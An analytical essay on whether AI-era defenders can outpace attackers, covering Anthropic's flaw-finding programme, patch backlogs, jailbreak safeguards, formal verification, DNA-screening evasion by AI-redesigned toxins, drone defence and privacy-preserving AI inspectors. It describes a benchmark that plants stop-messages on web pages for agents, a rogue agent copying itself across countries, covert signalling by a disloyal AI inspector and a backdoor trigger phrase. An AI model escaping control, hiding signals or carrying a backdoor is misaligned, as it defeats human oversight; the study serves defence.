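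The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) was more skeptical. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws and complained that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details. Epoch AI's review offers some support for his view on finding flaws, but not on exploiting them.

Drexler's argument doesn't depend much on who is right about this. He expects defenders to win partly by using far more resources than attackers, so finding the flaws through heavy spending on an ordinary model would support his argument almost as well as finding them with an exceptionally capable one. But if an ordinary model was enough, attackers could find many of the same flaws with models they already had, which would be worse for defenders.

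Attackers have so far made little use of the flaws Claude found. The security company VulnCheck tracked 442 published flaws that it could trace to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two (VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026)). VulnCheck takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. But the number would also be low if defenders had repaired the flaws in time, and attackers ignore most published flaws anyway, so it doesn't show whether the danger was exaggerated.

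### Finding, fixing and installing

A defender has to find a flaw, write a fix and install it before the lead runs out. In Anthropic's work on open-source software, which anyone may read and volunteers often maintain, checking and fixing flaws has been slower than finding them. By November 2, Anthropic's models had flagged 37,966 possible flaws, according to its public count (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94% of those they checked. Anthropic had sent 5,087 reports to maintainers, more than half of them without an outside check, and the maintainers had fixed 629 flaws.

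VulnCheck counted even fewer fixes, 217, in Anthropic's public ledger. It also calculated that between September 8 and November 2 the total number of findings rose by 11,813, while the ledger recorded 15 more fixes. That is about 215 findings a day and one fix every four days. The ledger probably omits some fixes, but it would have to omit nearly all of them for fixes to be keeping up with findings.

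| Stage | Measured pace | Help from AI so far |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | More than ten times as fast as before at several partners | Very large |
| Checking that it is real | One in six open-source findings checked by outside firms by November 2026 | Some, through fewer false alarms |
| Writing a fix | Two weeks on average for a serious open-source flaw | Large when a company owns the code |
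| Installing the fix | 43 days (median in 2025) | Little |

The two-week average comes from Anthropic's May update and presumably covers only flaws that were already fixed. Maintainers had by then fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them, so the true average is probably longer. The 43-day median comes from a study of more than 13,000 organizations by the telecommunications company Verizon, and was up from 32 days a year earlier, according to CyberScoop. The organizations had completely fixed only 26% of the flaws that the US government listed as known to be used by attackers, down from 38%.

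Suppose a partner found a serious flaw on the first day of Project Glasswing. If the fix took two weeks and the partner's customers took another 43 days to install it, a typical customer would be safe after 57 days, six days before Fable 5 came out. If the flaw had been found in the second week, or had gone unchecked for a week, that customer would still have been exposed at the release. Software companies also usually give maintainers 90 days' notice before publishing a flaw, which is longer than the whole period of exclusive access.

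Attackers have meanwhile become faster. Google's security researchers measure the average time between the release of a fix and the first attack on the flaw it repairs. That time fell from 63 days in 2018 to minus 7 days in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, so the first attack now comes, on average, a week before the fix. Installing fixes faster can't prevent those attacks. Defenders have to find the flaw before the attackers do, and finding flaws is the stage that AI has sped up most.

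But every flaw AI finds adds work to the slower stages. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly. Its policy is to agree on a manageable pace before it sends a project many reports, and to include a suggested fix, labeled with its origin, when its tools can produce one. A maintainer still has to check that the fix works and breaks nothing else, and The Hacker News cites research showing that AI-written fixes can introduce new flaws. Reports can also be wrong or unimportant. According to VulnCheck, curl's developers rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service and accepted six as minor flaws.

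Companies that own their code have moved much faster. In three weeks, Claude Security customers used an ordinary public model to repair more than 2,100 flaws. The Next Web notes that a person has to approve each repair, but that person usually works for the company and knows the code. Firefox's developers did even better, because they write the browser, repair it and send updates directly to their users. Repairs are slow when one group finds the flaw, a second has to fix it and thousands of others have to install the fix. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced wider access to that model and a $35 million fund for open-source security, which the company set up in August.

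The backlog is itself a risk. Drexler's red teams would produce a catalog of attacks that defenders had to keep secret, and Anthropic now has a small version of such a catalog. Anyone who stole its list of unrepaired flaws would have thousands of ways into software that people use every day. Anthropic publishes a digital fingerprint of each finding it has reported or plans to report, which doesn't reveal the flaw but lets outsiders check Anthropic's claims later. The fingerprints don't protect the list from theft. The longer a flaw goes unfixed, the more time attackers also have to find it independently. More than 1,600 of the findings have already turned out to be flaws that somebody else knew about.

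### Keeping the ability from attackers

If installing fixes stays slow, defenders can try to make attackers wait longer. Anthropic does this partly with separate AI systems that watch for requests about hacking. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that would get around Fable 5's safeguards for almost any request, and found none. But the AI Security Institute made progress toward one in a short test, and Anthropic thinks ruling them out completely is probably impossible. It hopes to make them slow and expensive enough that it can catch the people who use them.

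Safeguards that stop attackers also hinder defenders, because a company that tests its own network has to attack it. In October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals it has vetted. The Hacker News reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 simulated attack tasks. The safeguards blocked all 50 for ordinary users, 46 for users approved for defensive work, and none for users approved to run authorized attacks. With that last level of access, the model completed 34 tasks, as many as it did with no safeguards. Security at that level depends on checking who the users are, and an attacker who stole an approved user's account could use the model's full abilities.

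None of this works for a model whose weights anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot instead removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so the new one kept more than four fifths of its improvement despite the filtering.

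The small effect is unsurprising, because a model that understands programs well enough to write and repair them can also work out a good deal about how to break them. Someone with the model's weights could also train the missing knowledge back in. Filtering may still delay attackers who lack the skill or money to do that, but judging by these figures, defenders couldn't count on much extra time.

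### Software with a proof

Defenders can repair many flaws and still not be sure that none are left. Formal verification offers a way around this for some software. Engineers write a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what a program should do, and then prove that the program always does it. Unlike a test, which tries one input at a time, the proof covers every possible input. A simple program called a proof checker goes through each step and rejects the proof if any step doesn't follow.

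Drexler's example is seL4, an operating system kernel, the central program that controls what other programs may do. Researchers in Australia finished the main proof in 2009. It shows that the kernel's code does only what its specification allows, which rules out whole classes of common bugs, such as writing data outside its allotted memory. Later proofs showed that seL4 can keep one program from reading or changing another's data without permission. In a car, for example, if an intruder took over the media player, the kernel would stop it from controlling the brakes.

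The US military's research agency, DARPA, tried this approach on vehicles in a program called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which began in 2012. At the start, its red team took over a small commercial drone with little trouble. Engineers then rebuilt the most important software on several vehicles, including Boeing's Little Bird, an unmanned helicopter. In a 2015 trial, the red team had six weeks and began with access to one of the helicopter's computers, but it couldn't reach the flight controls.

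The engineers had used a small, proven part to separate the helicopter's flight controls from everything else, so a flaw in the camera software would give an intruder only the camera. This took much less work than proving every program correct would have. The seL4 kernel had about 8,700 lines of code, and its proof had about 200,000 lines and took about 11 person-years, not counting tool development. The Linux kernel has more than 30 million lines, so proving it correct at the same rate would take about 38,000 person-years.

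AI may change that calculation, because it can write proofs. By late 2026 AI systems had produced machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics and cryptography. A proof about an operating system is longer and has to change whenever the software does, but the checker works the same way. It rejects a false proof no matter who wrote it, so defenders can use proofs from an AI service they don't trust. Few other kinds of AI work are so easy to check, so proof writing is one of the best examples in support of Drexler's claim that people could safely use very capable services.

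People still have to make sure that the specification is right. Suppose a water company asks for software that opens a valve only for authorized staff, and an AI service writes a specification that counts anyone with a password as authorized. Even if the proof were perfect, the valve would still open for a thief with a stolen password. If AI services write both specifications and proofs, someone must read the specifications carefully, and that could become the new bottleneck.

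A proof also depends on assumptions about the world outside the program. In 2018 researchers revealed the Spectre and Meltdown flaws, which let programs exploit the way processors work to steal secrets, even from software with no mistakes in it. A proof also doesn't stop an employee from taking a bribe, and it protects only the machines that run the new software. A pumping station with a thirty-year-old controller isn't protected until somebody replaces the controller.

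### Replacing a defense that everyone uses

Replacement is slowest when the weakness is in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. A weak encryption method may be built into browsers, bank terminals, satellites and passports, each of which needs a fix, and the two ends of a connection have to change together or they can't communicate. An update also can't protect messages that an eavesdropper has already recorded, which become readable once somebody breaks the method.

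The move to quantum-resistant encryption began before AI made it more urgent. The US standards agency, NIST, published its first standards for this in 2024, and its draft timetable from that year allowed until 2035 to abandon the older methods. The move may take even longer. NIST told US agencies to stop using 1,024-bit keys for RSA, an older encryption method, by the end of 2013. Yet when Stephen Weis of Anthropic used Claude to break a record 896-bit RSA number in September 2026, he still warned that many organizations could now break 1,024-bit keys, which suggests that such keys remain in use.

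On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers of results about lattices, the mathematics behind the main new standards, that an internal Claude model had found. One describes a new attack that would use a quantum computer, and the other three support the security of some lattice systems. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, concluded that the attack doesn't break NIST's standards, though the panel expects the attack to improve. The panel advised people to continue switching to the new methods, and NIST said it remained confident in them.

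AI companies had also found weaknesses in cryptography that people use now but did not publish them. US officials urged organizations to switch faster but saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping anyone develop new attacks.

Withholding the findings makes sense if defenders need years and attackers could use the information in weeks. But it gives defenders more time only until somebody else makes the same discovery, and other developers' models may soon be able to. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued that nobody can assume such discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Secrecy also makes it harder for defenders to plan. A bank that doesn't know which method is weak, or how weak, can't easily tell whether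 replacing its encryption this year is the best use of its money.

Drexler's advice to prepare early fits cryptography well. NIST began its search for new cryptographic methods in 2016, long before anyone had a quantum computer that could break the old ones. But the new attack on lattices shows that AI can also weaken a replacement while people are still installing it. Defenders may therefore want systems that let them change encryption methods quickly, and a reserve method based on different mathematics.

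### Stopping an agent that is already running

If these defenses fail, defenders may have to stop a hostile agent mid-attack, without access to the computer it runs on. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) tests one way to do this. Its benchmark, KillBench, puts a message on a web page that an agent will read during a harmful task, such as collecting personal data. The message is meant to make the agent stop. The researchers tried four kinds of message on agents built from five AI models, with 550 harmful requests.

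Many agents refused some of the requests before seeing any message. Among the rest, the two most effective kinds of message stopped 47.1% and 46.3% of agents on average. One was a handwritten command, and the other was a text that an automated search had selected to persuade agents that their task was illegitimate. A legal warning stopped 22.6%, and a string of characters optimized to trigger refusals stopped 3.7%. The highest rate for any single combination of model and message was 98.1%.

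A rogue agent would probably be harder to stop than these averages suggest. When the agents had instructions to ignore stop messages, the better of the two leading methods worked only 16.4% of the time. An agent trying to keep running would also have a reason to ignore them. These figures also apply only if the agent sees the message, and a real agent might never visit the page or might skip that part of it.

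The messages also stopped agents that were doing nothing wrong. One of the models completed 79% of a set of harmless tasks with no message on the page, 22% with the automatically selected text, and less than 1% with the handwritten command. A shop that put such a message on every page would block most of its customers' agents along with the hostile ones. Lee and colleagues suggest using the messages only on sensitive pages, such as payment pages.

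KillBench tests only messages that an agent can choose to obey. Defenders can also cancel the agent's passwords, cut its network connections or ask the company that rents it computers to switch them off. These methods work without the agent's cooperation, but somebody must find the agent and have authority over the equipment it uses. An agent that had copied itself to computers in twenty countries could keep running until defenders had reached all of them.

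## Biological and physical attack as harder cases

A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but respirators, air filters and interceptors have to be manufactured, shipped and put in place. AI services that only produce designs would speed up just part of the process. Moderna finished designing its COVID-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. Testing and production took most of the year, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, so an instant design would have brought it to patients only about two days sooner.

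### Why attackers seem to have the advantage in biology

Unlike a bomb, a pathogen copies itself, so a small outbreak can become a pandemic without any more work by the attacker. If cases double every five days and nothing slows the spread, 100 infections become about 100 million in 100 days. International vaccine planners aim to have a new vaccine ready within 100 days, less than a third of the time the first COVID-19 vaccines took.

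Biological attacks are also becoming easier to attempt. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026) warn in *Deterrence by Resilience*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, that AI and cheaper DNA synthesis are giving more people abilities that once required a state program. A rogue AI would have an advantage over human attackers because it can't catch the disease, but it might still hold back if it needed healthy people to run its power stations.

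Defenders can keep attackers from getting dangerous DNA, notice an outbreak early, slow it with respirators and clean indoor air, and then produce vaccines and treatments.

### Screening DNA orders

Laboratories can order genes from companies that make DNA, and many of these companies use software to compare each order with the sequences of known pathogens and toxins. AI could weaken this check by redesigning a dangerous protein so that its sequence no longer resembles the known ones.

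In 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and two colleagues used AI to write alternative sequences for a known toxin and sent them to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper. The biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council told the researchers they probably shouldn't distribute their paper.

The full study appeared in *Science* two years later as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025). Bruce Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues used freely available design software to produce variants of many dangerous proteins, then ran them through the screening tools that DNA companies use. Some tools already caught the variants reliably, but others did not, and thousands got through. The developers then updated the tools. In *Toward AI-Resilient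 Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, an earlier version of the paper, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues report that the updated tools caught, on average, 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work.

This was a small version of Drexler's contest between red and blue teams. It also favored the attacker, as he advises, because the researchers treated a protein as a threat if a computer predicted that it might work. Later laboratory tests with harmless proteins suggested that this overestimated the design software. The researchers also had to protect a small catalog of attacks, and an international biosecurity organization in Geneva now controls access to the sensitive data from their follow-up work.

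The 3% that the tools missed is a weakness, but a less serious one than a similar gap in computer security. An intruder can try thousands of passwords anonymously, while a customer ordering DNA has to give the company a delivery address. Someone who kept trying to get orders past the tools would probably set off many alarms before succeeding.

Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested the updated tools more severely in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two of the four did well without changes, and newer versions of the other two improved. However, the researchers expect such screening to become less effective as design software improves, because it still depends on resemblance to known threats. *Beyond sequence similarity* instead proposes screening DNA by what it would do, starting with toxins because they are the easiest case. No such system was ready for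 use in mid-2026.

The bigger gap may be in who has to screen. On November 5, 2026 the White House issued a policy that will require scientists who receive federal money for life-science research to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that check their customers, screen orders with federally tested software and report suspicious orders. The policy also covers machines that make DNA in the laboratory, which must not run jobs that approved software hasn't cleared. It takes full effect in October 2027.

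But the policy doesn't cover private buyers who take no federal money, as the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) points out in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* A supplier that sells only to such buyers has little reason to pay for screening. Bills in both houses of Congress could close this gap. Leaders of American DNA companies and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI have called for mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

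Drexler wants AI to monitor gene synthesis everywhere, so other countries would also have to take part. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes similar efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules to keep American customers. The price of screening software need not be an obstacle, because *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes a free, automated service that keeps orders private. Reasonably good screening software already exists, but governments have not yet required everyone to use it.

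### Slowing an outbreak

If an attacker gets past screening, defenders need to notice the outbreak quickly. Sequencing the genetic material in sewage may reveal a pathogen that nobody was looking for. If cases double every five days, defenders who notice an outbreak 25 days earlier face one thirty-second as many cases. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues examine how existing monitoring failed during COVID-19 and how the United States could build, finance and govern a continuous system. In August 2026, much of this monitoring was still only planned.

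Respirators and clean air can protect people from an airborne pathogen before anyone has identified it. If a reusable respirator costs $30, one for each of about 340 million Americans would cost roughly $10 billion. Israel set a precedent for nationwide distribution by giving its citizens gas masks for more than 20 years. But people have to put respirators on in time and wear them properly.

Clean indoor air requires less effort from people, because filters, ventilation and germ-killing ultraviolet light work without anyone remembering to use them. But they take longer to install. A government that wanted clean air in every school would have to equip each building. In 2023, ASHRAE, an engineering society that writes ventilation standards, published one for controlling airborne infection, but building owners have to follow it only if a law or contract requires it.

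AI can help develop treatments. *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have designed proteins that bind to influenza and COVID-19 viruses, which could lead to better detectors and drugs. These would still have to go through trials and production, which accounted for nearly all of the time Moderna's vaccine took. Defenders could shorten these stages by testing general methods and building spare factories before an outbreak.

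### Whether biology has to favor the attacker

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues argue that biology favors the attacker and that governments must therefore keep dangerous AI models out of terrorists' hands. A reader of the Center for AI Safety's newsletter objected in a comment that they had neglected defense because they thought it was as hopeless as defense against nuclear weapons. The reader considered biological defense more tractable but didn't explain why.

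Partial protection does much more against a contagious disease than against missiles. Suppose a country can stop 75% of incoming missiles or 75% of infections. If an enemy launches 100 nuclear missiles, 25 get through and the country is in ruins. If each person with a new disease would normally infect three others, stopping 75% of infections reduces this to 3 × 0.25 = 0.75. Each group of 100 patients then infects only 75 people, who infect about 56, and the outbreak dies out.

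No single layer has to provide all of that protection. If each patient would otherwise infect three others, and clean air and respirators each halve that number, each patient infects 3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 others and the outbreak shrinks. With only one of the two layers, each patient would infect 1.5 others and the outbreak would keep growing.

A more contagious disease is much harder to stop. Measles can infect 12 or more people per patient in a population without immunity, so defenders would have to prevent over 91% of infections. Clean air also does little against a disease that spreads through food or insects, and an attacker could choose a pathogen with the defenses in mind. But filters and respirators can't be used to attack anyone, so a country that adopts them gives its neighbors little reason for alarm. They also prevent colds and flu, so taxpayers get some benefit even if no attack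 comes.

Hendrycks and colleagues are probably right about a country that has not prepared, since an outbreak can grow for months before there is a vaccine, but the reader may be right about a country with all the layers of defense in place. That would support Drexler's claim that preparation matters more than who has the advantage today. However, no country is close to having all the layers, and an attacker could strike before one does.

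### Drones, missiles and the cost of stopping them

The war in Ukraine shows that physical defense can cost far more than attack. Russia can build a Shahed attack drone for as little as $35,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs more than $3 million. Ukraine therefore spends about 85 times as much as Russia when it fires a Patriot at a drone, according to C4ISRNET (2026).

Ukraine now has a cheaper method, using small interceptor drones that cost $3,000 to $5,000 each and succeed a little over 60% of the time. Even at $5,000 per drone, destroying one Shahed costs about $8,300 on average, less than a quarter of what Russia spent to build it. In January 2026 Ukraine destroyed a record 1,704 Shaheds, 70% of them with interceptor drones. The figures are from DroneXL (2026).

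These prices leave out the radars, control stations and guidance systems that the interceptors need. DroneXL (2025) reports that Ukraine's defense minister considered this equipment the hard part, not the drones. Russia has adapted by fitting some Shaheds with jammers and turbojet engines, according to Newsday, so the advantage could shift again.

Nobody has found an equally cheap way to stop ballistic missiles, which are much faster. In the first week of the 2026 Iran war, Iran fired more than 500 of them and nearly 2,000 drones. Livingstone (2026), in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, reports that the defenders used over 800 Patriot interceptors in three days. Some Gulf states said they had stopped 80% to 90% of the attacks. They generally saved their Patriots for missiles and used aircraft, helicopters and short-range weapons against drones, as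 CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks* explains. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington.)

The defenses worked well, but they used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. The United States began the war with 2,330 of its newest Patriot interceptors and used between 1,060 and 1,430 in the first 39 days, according to Small Wars Journal (2026). By late July it had an estimated 759 to 827 left, as Stars and Stripes (2026) reports. At the earlier rate, those would last three to four weeks.

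A defender may still be right to fire a $4 million interceptor at a much cheaper missile, because what the interceptor protects matters more than the missile's price, as long as the defender has interceptors left for the next attack. The think tank JINSA estimates that interceptors prevented about $15 billion in property damage in Israel during its 2025 war with Iran, at roughly a tenth of that cost.

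### Whether AI-run factories could keep up

Drexler's answer to such shortages is AI-run production, which he expects to let defenders far outbuild attackers. In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, he adds that this advantage could neutralize existing weapons as well as new ones, and that states might use such production to change their military forces within years, or even months.

Cheaper production alone would not reverse the cost ratio. If AI-run factories cut the prices of Patriots and Shaheds by the same percentage, a defender who used a Patriot against a Shahed would still spend 85 times as much as the attacker. Ukraine reversed the ratio with a new kind of interceptor, which mass production then made useful. So AI services may help more at first by designing a cheap way to stop ballistic missiles than by cutting production costs. Officials hoped to have some cheaper interceptors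 on the battlefield by the end of 2026, according to *The arms race for cheaper anti-ballistic weapons is underway* (Livingstone, 2026).

A promising design can take a long time to become a working defense. The Pentagon spent more than $1 billion in fiscal year 2024 on research into lasers and similar weapons that would cost about $3 per shot, but Oman Observer's *How Iran’s low-tech drones have cost the US* reports that the Pentagon had not yet used them in the field.

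Ukraine offers the best evidence that production can grow quickly. Its government says the country's capacity to make interceptor drones grew eightfold (National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine, *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025*, 2026). If that took about a year, capacity doubled every four months. But interceptor drones are fairly simple, and Ukraine made them in ordinary factories, so this growth doesn't show how quickly AI-run factories could expand production of something as complicated as a Patriot.

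CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* estimates that the United States will need three years or more to replace the Patriots it used, mostly in those 39 days. Three years is about 28 times as long as 39 days, so factories would have to produce missiles roughly 28 times as fast to keep up with a war of that intensity. If capacity doubled every four months, as it may have done in Ukraine, reaching that rate would take about 19 months. Reaching it in five months would require capacity to double every month, along with enough rocket fuel, electronics and skilled labor or robots. Neither war produced an example of AI-run manufacturing on this scale.

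Drexler's expectation is still a forecast, so defenders can't count on future factories to stop an attack next year. Until those factories exist, finding a rogue agent's drone factory early would be cheaper than shooting down its drones. A small biological laboratory would be harder to find.

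## Monitoring and verification that keep secrets

Finding a drone factory or a small laboratory early means watching many people who have done nothing wrong. The defenders Drexler describes need reliable upper limits on the physical harm that any untrustworthy actor could do. Because nobody knows in advance who is untrustworthy, they would have to track all purchases of motors, synthetic DNA and computing power, which sounds like total surveillance.

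### The case against watching everyone

East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time employees for a country of 16 million, and they still couldn't read every letter or listen to every call. AI services could do both, so a government that had them could find the organizers of a protest before they had chosen a date, without needing thousands of loyal officers.

Promises of restraint are weak protection, because a later government can break them. Americans answered the 1940 census on a promise of secrecy. In 1942 Congress lifted that protection, and the Census Bureau helped the army find the neighborhoods where Japanese Americans lived so that the army could force them out.

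Surveillance can do harm even if officials follow every rule. People who think someone may be watching avoid unpopular books and meetings. Some laws are also bad, and people who broke them by hiding escaped slaves or sheltering Jews survived partly because the authorities couldn't see everything. Governments have abused surveillance many times, while no rogue superintelligence has attacked anyone. On this view, Drexler's defenders would accept a likely tyranny by governments to avoid a speculative one by rogue AI.

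Drexler takes this danger seriously, but he argues that seeing only two choices, invasive surveillance or vulnerability, depends on unstated assumptions about who receives the information, how they process it and who controls them. He proposes structured transparency instead, in which the watchers learn only the agreed facts.

### The five parts of structured transparency

Secret ballots already work this way, since everyone learns the result but not how their neighbors voted. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) adds the example of a bomb-sniffing dog, which can show that a bag is safe without revealing what is in it. Drexler suggested the term "structured transparency" and co-authored the paper's 2024 revision.

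Most information is harder to separate than the contents of a bag. A customer who shows a bartender her driver's license to prove her age also reveals her address. Once someone has copied a file, its owner can't control what happens to the copy. An inspector who looks at everything to prevent misuse could also misuse what they see. Trask and colleagues divide the solution into five parts and illustrate them with a letter.

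| Part | What it achieves | In a letter | Digital technique |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | People can process information without seeing it | The envelope | Secure multi-party computation |
| Output privacy | Nobody can work backward from the result to the private data | Leaving out sensitive details | Differential privacy |
| Input verification | The recipient can check where the information came from | The signature | Digital signatures |
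| Output verification | The recipient can check that the processing was correct | The wax seal | Zero-knowledge proofs |
| Flow governance | Nobody can change the agreed use alone | A safe with a combination lock | Keys split among several parties |

Suppose three companies sell drone motors, and the defenders want to know total sales without learning what any one company sold. The companies can compute the total using a simple form of secure multi-party computation. Each company splits its sales figure into three random numbers that add up to it, so a company that sold 200 motors might use 950, −1,200 and 450. It keeps one number and gives one to each of the other two companies. Each company then adds up the three numbers it holds and announces the sum. The three sums add up to total sales, but no company has seen more than one random piece of another's figure.

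The total can still reveal what one company sold. If it rises from 1,000 to 1,300 when a fourth company joins, and the others' sales haven't changed, the newcomer must have sold 300. Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random error to the published total. It works better for thousands of buyers than for four companies, because an error large enough to hide any one contributor distorts a larger group's total less.

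A company could also lie about its sales. To prevent this, the motor factory could digitally sign each delivery record. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing why, could then show that the company's figure matched its signed records. Another proof could show that the companies had calculated the total correctly. If the total looked alarming, the defenders might need keys from a judge, the police and an independent auditor before they could see who had bought the motors.

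These techniques partly solve the problem of overseeing the watchers, because an auditor can check their work without seeing the private data. But Trask and colleagues warn that the tools are morally neutral, and that one must ask whom a given flow of information is ideal for. A government could use flawless encryption to find its critics. The census case is harder because Congress changed the rules after people had answered. Splitting the keys helps only if the keyholders can refuse a government's order. Deleting records is safer because no later law can restore them.

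### Drexler's toolkit

Drexler proposes several controls that designers can combine. Redaction removes names and other identifying details. Rate limits cap the number of questions investigators can ask, so that a police force limited to 1,000 searches a month could investigate a plot but not watch a city of a million people. Query filters block certain kinds of question. Time windows can close old records to investigators, or keep recent ones secret until they no longer have tactical value. Some permissions need the agreement of several parties, who can also withdraw them after an abuse.

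He would let AI systems read far more than people do. Inside a secure boundary, the systems could follow any clue that might point to a bombing or a biological attack, but could report only specified kinds of threat. Human investigators would see those reports and could ask a limited number of questions about the case. Strong evidence would give them access to more, much as a court order does now.

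False alarms would be a serious problem. Suppose 100 people in a country of 300 million are planning an attack, and the AI finds all of them but also flags one innocent person in 100,000. It would flag about 3,000 innocent people, or 30 for every plotter. Investigators would therefore need to see the evidence without names at first, and the standard for revealing a name would have to be high.

Changing the list of reportable threats would also be technically easy. A system that can recognize people planning a bombing could probably learn to recognize people planning a labor strike. Drexler's controls make mass surveillance harder to carry out in secret or on one official's orders, but they don't protect people from a government that has captured all the keyholders.

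### Two states and a missile factory

Unlike citizens, states can each refuse to sign an agreement that reveals too much. Suppose a country says one of its factories makes only short-range interceptors, but its neighbor fears the factory also makes missiles for bombing cities. The country wants to hide the interceptors' guidance system and how many it produces.

The parties first have to agree on a fact to check. A limit on a missile's size and fuel is better than a declaration that it is an interceptor, because the limit restricts how far the missile can carry a warhead, whatever its owner intends. The declaration is not enough because interceptors can also be used to attack, as Russia has done by firing air-defense missiles at ground targets in Ukraine. A limit on size and fuel also comes closer to Jervis's test of whether a weapon can enter another country's territory.

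The two states then put a scale and an X-ray machine at the factory gate. A sealed computer compares every missile with the limits, and software removes the guidance section from each image. Both states sign the sensors' readings so that neither can substitute false ones. Once a month the computer reports whether everything was within the limits. The neighbor can't ask it anything else, but can demand four visits a year. Opening the stored images requires keys from both states and a neutral third country, and the computer deletes the images after a year.

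Checking every missile is much more reliable than checking a sample. Human inspectors who could scan only 60 of 1,000 missiles a month would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one forbidden missile if the host hid 50 among the interceptors, but only about a 46% chance if it hid 10. Letting people scan every missile would reveal how many interceptors the host makes, whereas the sealed computer can scan them all and keep that number secret.

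Rivals have accepted cruder versions of this. From 1988, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk. They X-rayed rail cars leaving the factory to check that they held a permitted missile, not a banned one that could fit in the same container. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a plant in Utah. Drexler also cites the two countries' agreement to leave their missile silos visible to satellites, which let each side count the other's missiles without learning everything about them.

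Monitoring the gate covers only what passes through it. The host could build missiles in a second factory, so the neighbor also needs some way to limit what could exist elsewhere, perhaps by tracking rocket fuel.

### An inspector that both sides can erase

An X-ray machine can't show whether an interceptor's software has a hidden mode for attacking cities. To find that out, someone would have to read the source code and probably the engineers' test records. The host would never let a foreign expert do this, because the expert would remember how the guidance system worked.

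An AI inspector could read all of the secret material and report one agreed fact, and the two states could then erase its memory so that it retained nothing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, similarly suggest that an AI system trusted by both sides could examine a country's AI models. They think it could check complicated properties without revealing secrets, but only if AI technology develops favorably.

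Limiting an inspector to yes-or-no answers protects the host even if the inspector is disloyal. An inspector that answers once a month for ten years could transmit only 120 bits, about 15 letters of text, even if it used every answer as a secret signal. It would have to answer at fixed times, because otherwise it could also signal through delays. It could smuggle out much more in a ten-page report explaining its answers.

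*Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a working system that allows longer reports. An AI handles private material on protected hardware and can alert the company that provides it to a problem only by sending a signed report that the user can also see. In a test, the reports that left the system matched the ones the user saw, and an investigation report didn't repeat the user's secret. Although the user could see every disclosure, the AI chose what to black out, so the user still had to rely on its judgment.

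Both states would have to trust the inspector's hardware, software and training. The host fears that the inspector will leak secrets, since a chip could contain a hidden transmitter or the software could save a copy of what the inspector had read. The neighbor fears that it will lie, because the people who trained it could have taught it to approve any code that contained a certain phrase.

Drexler argues that rivals can "bootstrap trust" by making the monitoring system itself transparent. The more they can see of how others designed, built and operate it, the more assurance they can have. They can start with an imperfect system and improve it, which matters because no state could prove at the outset that every part was safe.

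Suppose the host supplies ten identical computers. The neighbor picks five at random to take apart, then picks one of the others to install. If the host has tampered with one of the ten, the neighbor has a 50% chance of finding it, and it has only a 10% chance of being installed. Tampering with more of them doesn't improve the host's odds. If the states install three computers from separate batches and require all of them to agree, the chance that all three have been tampered with is at most 1 in 1,000.

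This works only if the neighbor can recognize tampering when it opens a computer. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking a chip's physical layout against its published design as an open research problem. Extra computers don't help if they all share a flawed design.

Software is easier to check, because both sides can read it and sometimes prove that it does what they agreed on, as engineers did with the seL4 kernel. Training is the hardest part to check, since nobody can yet read a large model's weights and be sure what it will do. Each state could train its own AI inspector, and they could send people to check whenever the two inspectors disagreed. A state whose inspector kept raising false alarms would gradually lose credibility, but until then its rival would have to put up with the visits.

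### Checking how others use AI

The defenders' limits also have to cover computing power, because a rogue agent needs computers and a state that promised not to build one might be lying. According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors have to check both that known data centers are being used as their owners say and that nobody has a large number of AI chips elsewhere.

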